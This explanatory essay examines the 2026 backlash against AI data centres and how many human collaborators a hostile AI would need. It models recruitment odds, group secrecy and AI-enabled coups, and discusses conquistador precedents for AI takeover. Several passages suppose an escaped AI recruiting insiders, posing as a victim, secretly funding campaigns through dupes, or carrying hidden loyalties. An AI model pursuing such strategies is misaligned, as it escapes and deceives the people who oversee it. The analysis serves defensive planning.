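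Some officials have lost their seats over data centres. In Independence, Missouri, five council members voted for a $6.2 billion funding package for a data centre. By September, voters had removed three of the five, according to the Kansas City Star headline in Tony's Kansas City's *Independence Data Center Recall Aftermath ALMOST Explained* (2026). The third, John Perkins, lost his recall election, with 68% voting against him (Talking Points Memo's *Local Pol Bounced Hard Over Data Center* (2026)). *Independence's AI data center decision cost another council member his seat* (Taborda, 2026) reported that this was the first time voters in Independence had recalled a council member. A photograph with that article shows a woman holding a sign that reads "vote AI in? we will vote you out!"

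In Festus, also in Missouri, voters removed council members who had approved a $6 billion data centre. Opponents then petitioned for recall votes on the mayor and three councilmen, but the council rejected the motions 4 to 3 (Carbery, in *Festus City Council derails recalls*).

The effect on larger elections is harder to isolate. Voters in Georgia and Maine chose governors who had called for a pause in data centre construction. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win Congress. But voters were also thinking about prices, corruption and immigration raids, and six weeks earlier Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence that the issue consistently decided elections.

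### The industry's money

AI companies and their investors responded with political spending, much of it through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, started with $140 million, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). That reportedly included $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, favours stricter regulation and received $1 million from Dario Amodei.

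Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on party primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature. Bores lost, but he thought the spending had at least drawn attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

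The networks then largely avoided close races, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Their biggest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losers. But about $170 million of the total was cryptocurrency money, so the results are a poor measure of how AI money affects elections.

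How some of the money was moved may matter more for collaboration. Sledge's investigation found that Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. An AI with money and a human ally might try something similar, and voters would be unable to shame the donor if they didn't know who it was.

### Violence

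Two attacks in one week of April 2026 targeted people associated with AI. On 6 April someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". On 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson, among other offences (The Next Web (2026)).

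Investigators said the man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home had written of his fear that AI would lead to human extinction. Police also found a manifesto that called for the killing of AI executives and investors, according to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). Details about his mental health emerged at a court hearing in July (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that someone also fired a gun at the home within three days of the first attack, but that the authorities linked only the petrol bomb to hatred of AI.

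The main safety groups condemned the violence at once. PauseAI acknowledged in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, both said he had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). The Soufan Center found a limited but notable number of online messages supporting him.

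Most of the violent comments it found were threats to sabotage data centres, and some of the most menacing were about local decisions. It cites the researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who expects attackers to turn to local officials as executives improve their security, much as some Luddites turned from guarded mills to the mills' owners. If he is right, private revenge would fall on whoever is easiest to find. An innocent councillor, who has a published address and holds public meetings, would be far easier to find than someone secretly helping an AI.

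### What people object to

The most common objection to data centres is rising energy bills, which 67% of voters cited in a survey by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies. About half were concerned about the local environment. Water use matters most in dry regions. A proposed data centre in California's Imperial County, for example, could use 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River. The industry replies that it uses less water than other industries.

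The complaint about electricity bills is partly justified. Bove cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in neighbourhoods with data centres. But in most of the country, storms and the utilities' own investments have probably raised prices more than data centres have.

A second set of objections concerns who decides and who benefits. In the same survey, 59% complained that companies would keep most of the gains from AI. Ruddock quotes Matthew Rodriguez, co-founder of the Amanecer People's Project in El Paso, who thought rural Texans had understood that the people closing their schools were also giving billions to data centres. Residents also resent secrecy. Festus approved its data centre before anyone had publicly named the company that would run it.

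Opponents also have fears about AI itself, including unemployment and the loss of human control. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead analyst, thinks these fears now drive much of the opposition. He told Bove that people who fight data centres far from their own homes are opposing AI.

News reports usually support this with the Milltown survey, in which only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home. This is weak evidence that their anger has little to do with the building, because the figure for all respondents was also 8%. Opponents were therefore about as likely as anyone else to have a data centre nearby. Many people also live near one without knowing it. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre. Pew's finding that living near one makes little difference to people's opinions of data centres is better support for Vila.

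These motives would affect potential collaborators differently. Someone who fears losing control to AI has a reason to refuse a hostile AI whatever it offers, but someone who is angry about her electricity bill might not object to an AI that paid it.

### Why the polls disagree

Polls in the spring and summer of 2026 gave very different pictures of how many Americans would accept a data centre nearby. These are the main ones:

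| Pollster | Date | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milltown Partners | 10–20 May | A data centre near their home | 38% in favour, 34% opposed |
| Gallup | Published in May | A data centre near them | Over 70% strongly or somewhat opposed |
| Heatmap Pro | Published in June | A data centre near their home | About 70% opposed |
| Reuters/Ipsos | June | A data centre in their community for the AI projects of firms such as Meta and Amazon | 14% in favour |

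Heatmap Pro had found Americans about evenly divided nine months earlier, so opinion had moved quickly. But timing can't explain the gap between the Milltown and Gallup results, which came out within weeks of each other.

Part of the explanation is that 28% of Milltown's respondents neither supported nor opposed a local data centre. Pollsters who don't offer a middle answer, or who count mild opposition along with strong opposition, will record more opponents. This can't fully explain the gap, because even if that entire 28% had chosen to oppose, total opposition would have been 62%, still below Gallup's figure.

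Wording probably matters too. The Reuters/Ipsos question mentioned AI and named large companies, and far fewer people were in favour than in Milltown's poll. If the wording caused that difference, people may mind a data centre more when they think about who will use it.

The samples also differed. Milltown surveyed 6,872 registered voters from online panels and deliberately included extra people from Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, which all had data centre projects under way (Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*). Pollsters can correct for this by giving those people's answers less weight. Milltown's clients include leading AI companies, which is a reason for care but doesn't show that the result is wrong. Other results in its survey were unfavourable to the industry, with 49% supporting a moratorium on new data centres and only 16% opposing one.

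Firm opponents probably make up between a third and slightly over half of the public, and many others will likely join them if they have to choose a side in a poll or a vote.

### Opposition in other countries

Opposition extends beyond the United States, though much less information is available about it elsewhere. Malaysia had its first protest at a data centre construction site in February 2026, over health and the environment. In Aragon, Spain, where Amazon, Microsoft and others have been building a European hub, residents have brought legal challenges. The Soufan Center reports similar disputes in countries including Finland, France, Chile and the Netherlands. In Spain, as in many American towns, people seem angrier with the politicians who approved the projects than with the companies.

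This gives some reason to think companies driven out of one country would meet resistance in the next. But nobody has published a count of blocked projects abroad to compare with the American count, and a government that wants the investment may overrule its residents.

### Whether the movement makes helping an AI shameful

People who hope the backlash will deter collaborators can cite Independence, where council members lost their seats for approving a building and its funding. An official who openly favoured a hostile AI could expect far worse. Politicians thinking of delaying a shutdown or blocking an investigation would have to consider voters who already suspect them of being too close to the industry.

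The movement has put pressure on councillors, companies and executives, but private individuals have much less to fear from it. More than a billion people have carried on using AI every week. None of HumansFirst's demands concerns what people do with a chatbot at home, and many of its supporters presumably use one.

The movement might hinder collaborators more through its demand for openness than through shame. Developers have often asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements about projects, which some states have begun to restrict. A front company would find it harder to build a server site if hundreds of local groups insisted on knowing who owned the site, who would use it and where its power would come from. Rogelberg reports that in some places a rumour alone brought out opponents before a developer had filed any plans.

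However, the groups are looking for very large buildings. Maine's bill would have applied only to data centres needing at least 20 megawatts. If an AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 20 megawatts is enough for 10,000 chips. Someone running a few hundred chips in a rented warehouse would be far below the limit, and the neighbours might never notice.

### Whether an AI could use the anger

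The same anger might also help a hostile AI find allies. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, both warn that a few technology companies have too much power, and many voters agree. An AI that escaped from one of those companies could present itself as another victim. It could offer campaigners internal documents to prove what the company had done, or promise to share the wealth it created more fairly. That promise would be familiar to voters, since both Sanders and Trump have expressed support for some kind of public fund to distribute AI's profits.

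This is speculation, and the movement's aims make it less likely. A hostile AI needs computers, so in the long run it would want the data centres that the movement is trying to stop. People who fear AI itself would also be poor recruits. The best prospects would be people who object only to AI's owners, but they might also be put off if they noticed that the AI was asking for more power than any company had.

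An AI could avoid that difficulty by staying hidden. It might pay for a campaign against a data centre that a rival system was going to use, as a Norfolk farmer once bribed men to break a threshing machine. The campaigners would sincerely want what they were campaigning for, but they would be the AI's dupes rather than its collaborators.

Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind a $100 billion data centre project in Utah, has already claimed that Chinese entities fund some of the national groups opposing such projects. Experts told Rogelberg that the opposition was organic and that there was little evidence of Chinese interference. If people learned that a hostile AI had paid even one local group, companies could accuse all the others of taking such money, and most of those groups could not disprove it.

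## How few collaborators would be enough

If stigma and fear of punishment stopped 99 out of every 100 potential collaborators, an AI that needed a million helpers would probably fail, but an AI that needed only one might be unaffected.

How many helpers an AI needs depends on the task. Copying a file or opening a door takes one person with the right access. Running a server site for years takes a small organisation, because somebody has to repair the machines, pay the bills and deal with inspectors. At least some of these people would learn whom they were working for. Governing a country takes a population that mostly obeys. People would have to staff power stations and collect taxes, but few of them would have to like the AI or have helped it win.

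Holden Karnofsky argued that a few human allies could be enough to protect AIs while people could still switch them off. That is a much smaller task than governing people.

### One person with the right access

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI can reach 1 billion people, 1 in 100,000 of them would knowingly help it, and 1 in 1,000 of those has access to something useful. The AI could then reach 10,000 willing people, about 10 of whom have useful access.

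To find the chance that there is at least one such person, start with the chance that there are none. A million of the people the AI can reach have useful access, and each has a 99.999% chance of being unwilling to help. Multiplying 0.99999 by itself a million times gives about e^(−10), or 0.00005, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The chance of at least one helper is therefore 1 − e^(−10), or 99.995%. The same method shows what happens if fewer people are willing, or if the AI needs three helpers:

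| Share of people willing to help | Expected number with useful access | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | 0.02% |

A campaign of stigma or punishment that cut people's willingness to help an AI to a tenth would be a great success. It would probably stop an AI that needed three helpers, but an AI that needed only one would still have a better than even chance of succeeding.

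Reducing access works just as well as reducing willingness in this model, and it may be easier. A company may be able to cut off nine out of ten employees from its most sensitive systems, but it can't make its employees ten times more loyal. If only 200 people in the world could give the AI what it wanted, and 1 in 100,000 people were willing, the chance that at least one of the 200 would help would be about 1 in 500.

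Requiring two people to act together seems to help even more. Suppose the million people with useful access work in teams of ten, and nobody can do anything dangerous without a teammate's agreement. The chance that at least one team contains two willing people is then about 1 in 2,000.

However, that figure assumes that one person's willingness is independent of a colleague's. Colleagues influence each other and often share a view of the world. If each teammate of a willing person had even a 1 in 100 chance of going along with them, the chance of finding a willing pair somewhere would rise from 1 in 2,000 to nearly 60%. A two-person rule is still worth having, but it protects much better when the second person comes from another department.

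Willingness to collaborate may also depend on a person's access. Employers vet people for sensitive jobs, which should make collaborators rarer in those jobs. But Dean Ball described resignation to AI control as common inside AI companies, where many of the people who would be most useful as collaborators work.

Events could also change many people's willingness at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis in which ten well-placed people would help the AI, and otherwise nobody would. The expected number of helpers is still 1, as in the middle row of the table, but the chance of at least one is 10% instead of 63%.

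### Finding that person

The ten willing people in the example are scattered among a billion, and the AI doesn't know who they are. Anyone it approaches by mistake could report it.

Suppose 1 in 100 of those who refuse would report the approach. An AI that approached people at random would have to ask about 100,000 people to find one who was willing, with or without useful access, and would be reported about 1,000 times along the way. It would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a yes before the first report. If it could choose people so well that 1 in 100 said yes, that chance would be roughly even.

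This makes readiness to report an AI as important as unwillingness to help it. If 10 in 100 people who refused also reported the AI, the more selective AI's chance would fall from about a half to about 1 in 11. Most people would refuse to help a hostile AI, so a society could gain a lot by giving them somewhere to report it and reason to expect to be taken seriously. The calculation assumes the authorities believe the first report and can act on it, which may not be true if they receive thousands of false ones.

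### Keeping a larger group secret

A hostile AI that needs an organisation has to worry about its own traitors, as the Luddites did. If each member of a group has a 5% chance of informing on it, a group of ten stays secret with a probability of 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.60. Larger groups do much worse:

| Members | Chance of secrecy if each has a 5% chance of informing | If each has a 1% chance |
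|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

If each member's 5% risk is yearly, a group of ten has about a 21% chance of staying secret for three years.

These probabilities also assume that people decide independently, which could make them too high or too low. When one member seems likely to talk, the others have a reason to talk first, so fear can spread through a group. But if members inform mainly in response to the same event, large groups are more likely to stay secret than the table shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI suffers a public defeat, after which each member has a 50% chance of informing, and that otherwise nobody informs. Each member's overall chance of informing is still 5%, but a group of 50 stays secret with a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.08.

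The model also assumes that every member can expose all the others, which overstates the risk to a group whose members know little about each other. It also leaves out investigators, who can find a group without an informer.

Even so, the need for secrecy limits organisations far more than it limits individuals. A hostile AI that could do most of the work itself would have little reason to risk recruiting a group of 50. One that needed hundreds of human technicians would probably have to act openly or deceive most of them.

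### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

An AI that acted openly would need many people to obey it. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looked for precedents among three European commanders of the early sixteenth century who conquered far larger societies. He warned that he was not a historian, and his figures are approximate:

| Commander | Target | European soldiers | Local help |
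|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | The Aztec empire, with several million people | About 500 on landing and 1,000 at the final assault | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final assault |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | The Inca empire, which was much bigger | 168 on arrival | Some Inca generals, and emperors who ruled as puppets |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Important ports around the Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 | Allies gained from local conflicts |

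The Europeans had better weapons, but Kokotajlo doubts that these were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and expert training in using it, would not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of invading unfamiliar places. They knew which promises they could break, and they found people who would fight for them.

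In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk later that year, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A would-be ruler doesn't have to beat everyone at once, because he can win a small battle, gain allies from it and take them into the next one. People also tend to back whichever claimant they expect others to back, so each success makes the next one easier. In the discussion afterwards, Kokotajlo put the native share of Cortés's army at 98%.

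He therefore suggests imagining an AI takeover as a war between two human factions, one of which has AI advisers. That faction wins, but by the end its advisers are the real rulers and use the people who obey them to suppress those who don't.

### Objections to the precedents

Matthew Barnett and others objected that disease explains the American conquests better than cunning does. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off a civil war between two of the emperor's other sons. By some estimates, 60% to 90% of the Inca died within a few years. Europeans also failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and people there had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas. Barnett also expects future conflicts to have humans and AIs on both sides.

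Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso. He also argued that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, the Spaniards had still beaten opponents about 1,000 times their size. Barnett thought this misunderstood the effect of such a loss, because a society that has lost nine people in ten doesn't work like a smaller version of itself when nobody knows who is in command.

Kokotajlo conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long histories. Historians disagree about how severe the 1520 epidemic in Mexico was. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, quotes Francis Brooks as concluding that it was only "a mild attack of smallpox". Others describe a catastrophe, made worse by Spanish cruelty. In either case, the disease also killed many of Cortés's allies, and he still needed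 those who survived.

A more serious problem is that Kokotajlo searched for successful conquerors, and such a search leaves out the failures. When someone asked him about those, he guessed that between six and twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and he did not know how many attempts on India had failed. He argues that three such conquests from one corner of Europe within about 30 years can hardly be a coincidence. He had also predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third example, and he found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. But the three successes weren't independent, since Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. They show that a small force can sometimes succeed, but not how often.

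The people of Mexico never thought of themselves as one side, and this is the objection that matters most for species solidarity. Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that they saw the war as a native civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part.

Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo calls it a myth that the Tlaxcalans were traitors to their people. They fought the Spaniards first, then allied with them in the hope of defeating the Aztecs. Mesoamerican conquerors usually took tribute and left local rulers in place, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed.

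Even Tlaxcala was divided. According to the historian Ross Hassig, a commander named Xicotencatl ignored four demands from his rulers to stop fighting the Spaniards, and gave in only after some of his troops withdrew. He later urged the rulers not to renew the alliance, but they rejected his advice.

Someone who believes in species solidarity can reasonably object that the Spanish conquest of Mexico is a poor comparison. The Aztecs and Tlaxcalans had no word for what they shared against Europeans, whereas people today already have the idea of humanity and have read many stories about machines attacking it. Rivalry between nations could still divide them, though.

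The precedents also don't show that a few collaborators are enough. The conquerors were few, but Cortés had at least 80 local warriors for every Spaniard in the final assault. An AI in the Spaniards' position would need an enormous number of human helpers, and widespread loyalty to humanity could prevent its takeover. But an AI that could run millions of copies of itself wouldn't be as outnumbered as the Spaniards were.

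The Tlaxcalans' example is only partly encouraging for would-be collaborators. They kept some self-government for the rest of the sixteenth century, partly by telling the Spanish king that they had always been loyal. But Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards broke treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

### How empires ruled with so few officials

Holding conquered territory took local help too. In the 1970s, the British historian Ronald Robinson said that historians had relied too much on events in Europe to explain European empires. He asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" controlled such varied societies in Africa and Asia. He argued that local people who worked with the colonisers helped create the empires, kept them going and eventually helped end them.

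*The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'* (Richens, 2009) reports that in the late 1930s barely 3,000 European administrators governed nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies, or about one for every 30,000 people. The administrators ruled mainly through chiefs and customary law. Where no chief existed, they appointed one, but he could do little unless local people accepted him.

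Colonial rulers' dependence on local collaborators gave local people some power over them. Richens describes how colonial officials who claimed to uphold tradition then had to respect it, which frustrated their attempts to let individuals buy and sell land. In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues add that colonial governments lost touch with their subjects when they replaced chiefs with their own bureaucracies, and that this was one of the main causes of decolonisation. An AI that ruled through people might face the same difficulty as long as it needed them.

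Bührer and colleagues criticise Robinson for concentrating on elites, when clerks, soldiers, interpreters and teachers also made empires work. They usually prefer "cooperation" to "collaboration", because "collaboration" suggests treason, and people could hardly betray a nation that did not yet exist. They admit that "cooperation" can make exploitation sound friendlier than it was, since colonial states often turned to violence when people would not cooperate. They reserve "collaboration" for people who helped the colonisers knowing that this would destroy the local order and make ordinary people's lives worse. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served Indian rulers, offered his services to the British in the 1770s although he could see that the East India Company was draining Bengal's wealth.

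People like Khan would be collaborators with an AI in the full sense, but a colonial state needed far more people who just kept doing their jobs. A hostile AI that had already taken control might need many such people too. An electrician who kept a city's power on would be helping both the AI and her neighbours. She could not easily help one without the other, so loyalty to other humans might be what kept her at work.

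### When rulers need fewer people

Even a dictator today relies on soldiers, officials and workers who may refuse his orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI systems could remove this dependence by doing those people's jobs.

The report is mainly about humans who seize power with AI's help, such as a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company. It describes three ways in which AI could make this easier:

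- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, and he could even discard the people who had supported his coup.
- Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. If those systems then helped to design their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached the armed forces.
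- A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them for strategy, propaganda, hacking or designing weapons.

Replacing people with machines can make a coup much more likely to succeed, even if nobody becomes less loyal, because a few unusual people can more easily decide the outcome when fewer are involved. Suppose a plotter needs the support of 300 out of 600 soldiers, and each has a 20% chance of going along with the coup. If they decide independently, about 120 will, and the chance of reaching 300 is practically zero. If ten operators control drones with the same firepower and the plotter needs five of them, the same 20% chance each gives him about a 1 in 30 chance of success. If a single operator controls everything, his chance is 1 in 5.

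Assuming that soldiers act independently makes large armies look safer than they are, because soldiers follow their officers and watch one another. Davidson and his colleagues note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. AI might therefore make a coup easier without replacing a whole army.

Davidson has warned that a human coup could turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* gave another reason to expect this: the plotter could not easily use humans to control the AI while relying on it to seize power. The AI might then need no human collaborator other than the plotter.

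Whether an AI could do without the rest of the population depends largely on robots. Software can already do a great deal of office work, and a company can copy it almost instantly. But repairing a transformer, unloading a ship or building a chip factory requires physical labor, and each robot that might do it has to be manufactured with its own motors and batteries. Robots also need spare parts, which other machines or people have to make. Until robots can maintain one another and the industries that supply them, an AI that lost all human cooperation would eventually stop working.

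This protects people less than it seems to, because an AI may be able to replace soldiers before it can replace the other workers it needs. Armed drones are simpler than a machine that can do everything an electrician does, so an AI could have a force that never refused orders while it still depended on human electricians. If the electricians threatened to strike, the AI could threaten them with the drones. It would need only their obedience, not their loyalty, as the South Vietnamese government did with the peasants it had moved into camps.

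The best time to prevent this is before machines can replace people in both roles. Davidson and his colleagues worry most about the armed forces, where rivalry between countries could push governments to adopt autonomous weapons before they have adequate safeguards. A law that kept humans in a position to refuse orders would preserve some of the protection that large armies give now. It would have to keep enough of them that no one could get around the safeguard by bribing or threatening a single person.

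### Why the 3.5% rule does not give the answer

Campaigners often cite a "3.5% rule", based on the work of the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. According to the rule, no government has withstood a movement that mobilised 3.5% of the population against it at its peak. This might seem to suggest that an AI would need a similar share of people on its side, or that the same share could overthrow an AI.

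Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, says the 3.5% rule describes past movements and doesn't guarantee success in future ones. In Bahrain, a nonviolent movement failed between 2011 and 2014 although more than 6% of the population had taken part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth thinks organisation, momentum and leadership are probably as important as numbers, and often develop before large numbers of people join.

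According to the encyclopedia article *3.5% rule*, Alexei Anisin argues that the original data left out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions. Leaving out failures would make nonviolent protest look more effective than it is. Chenoweth and a colleague have since added cases and corrected errors.

The 3.5% rule counts people who protest in public against a government, so even better data would not make it apply to collaborators. A secret helper's value depends on what he has access to, and he may be more useful if nobody else joins him. In the example with a billion people, ten well-placed helpers might be enough, while 3.5% would be 35 million.

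The rule is more relevant to resistance after an AI has taken control, but it may fail then too. Protesters can bring down a government partly because soldiers, officials and workers may stop obeying it. A government that needed none of them could ignore a crowd of any size, or attack it without worrying that its forces would refuse.

People may also act too late. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes a study of 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which democracies began to lose their freedoms. Nearly 70% ended in authoritarian rule. Other research found that most countries that became authoritarian eventually reversed course, especially in the last 30 years. But the rulers of those countries still needed human soldiers, officials and workers.
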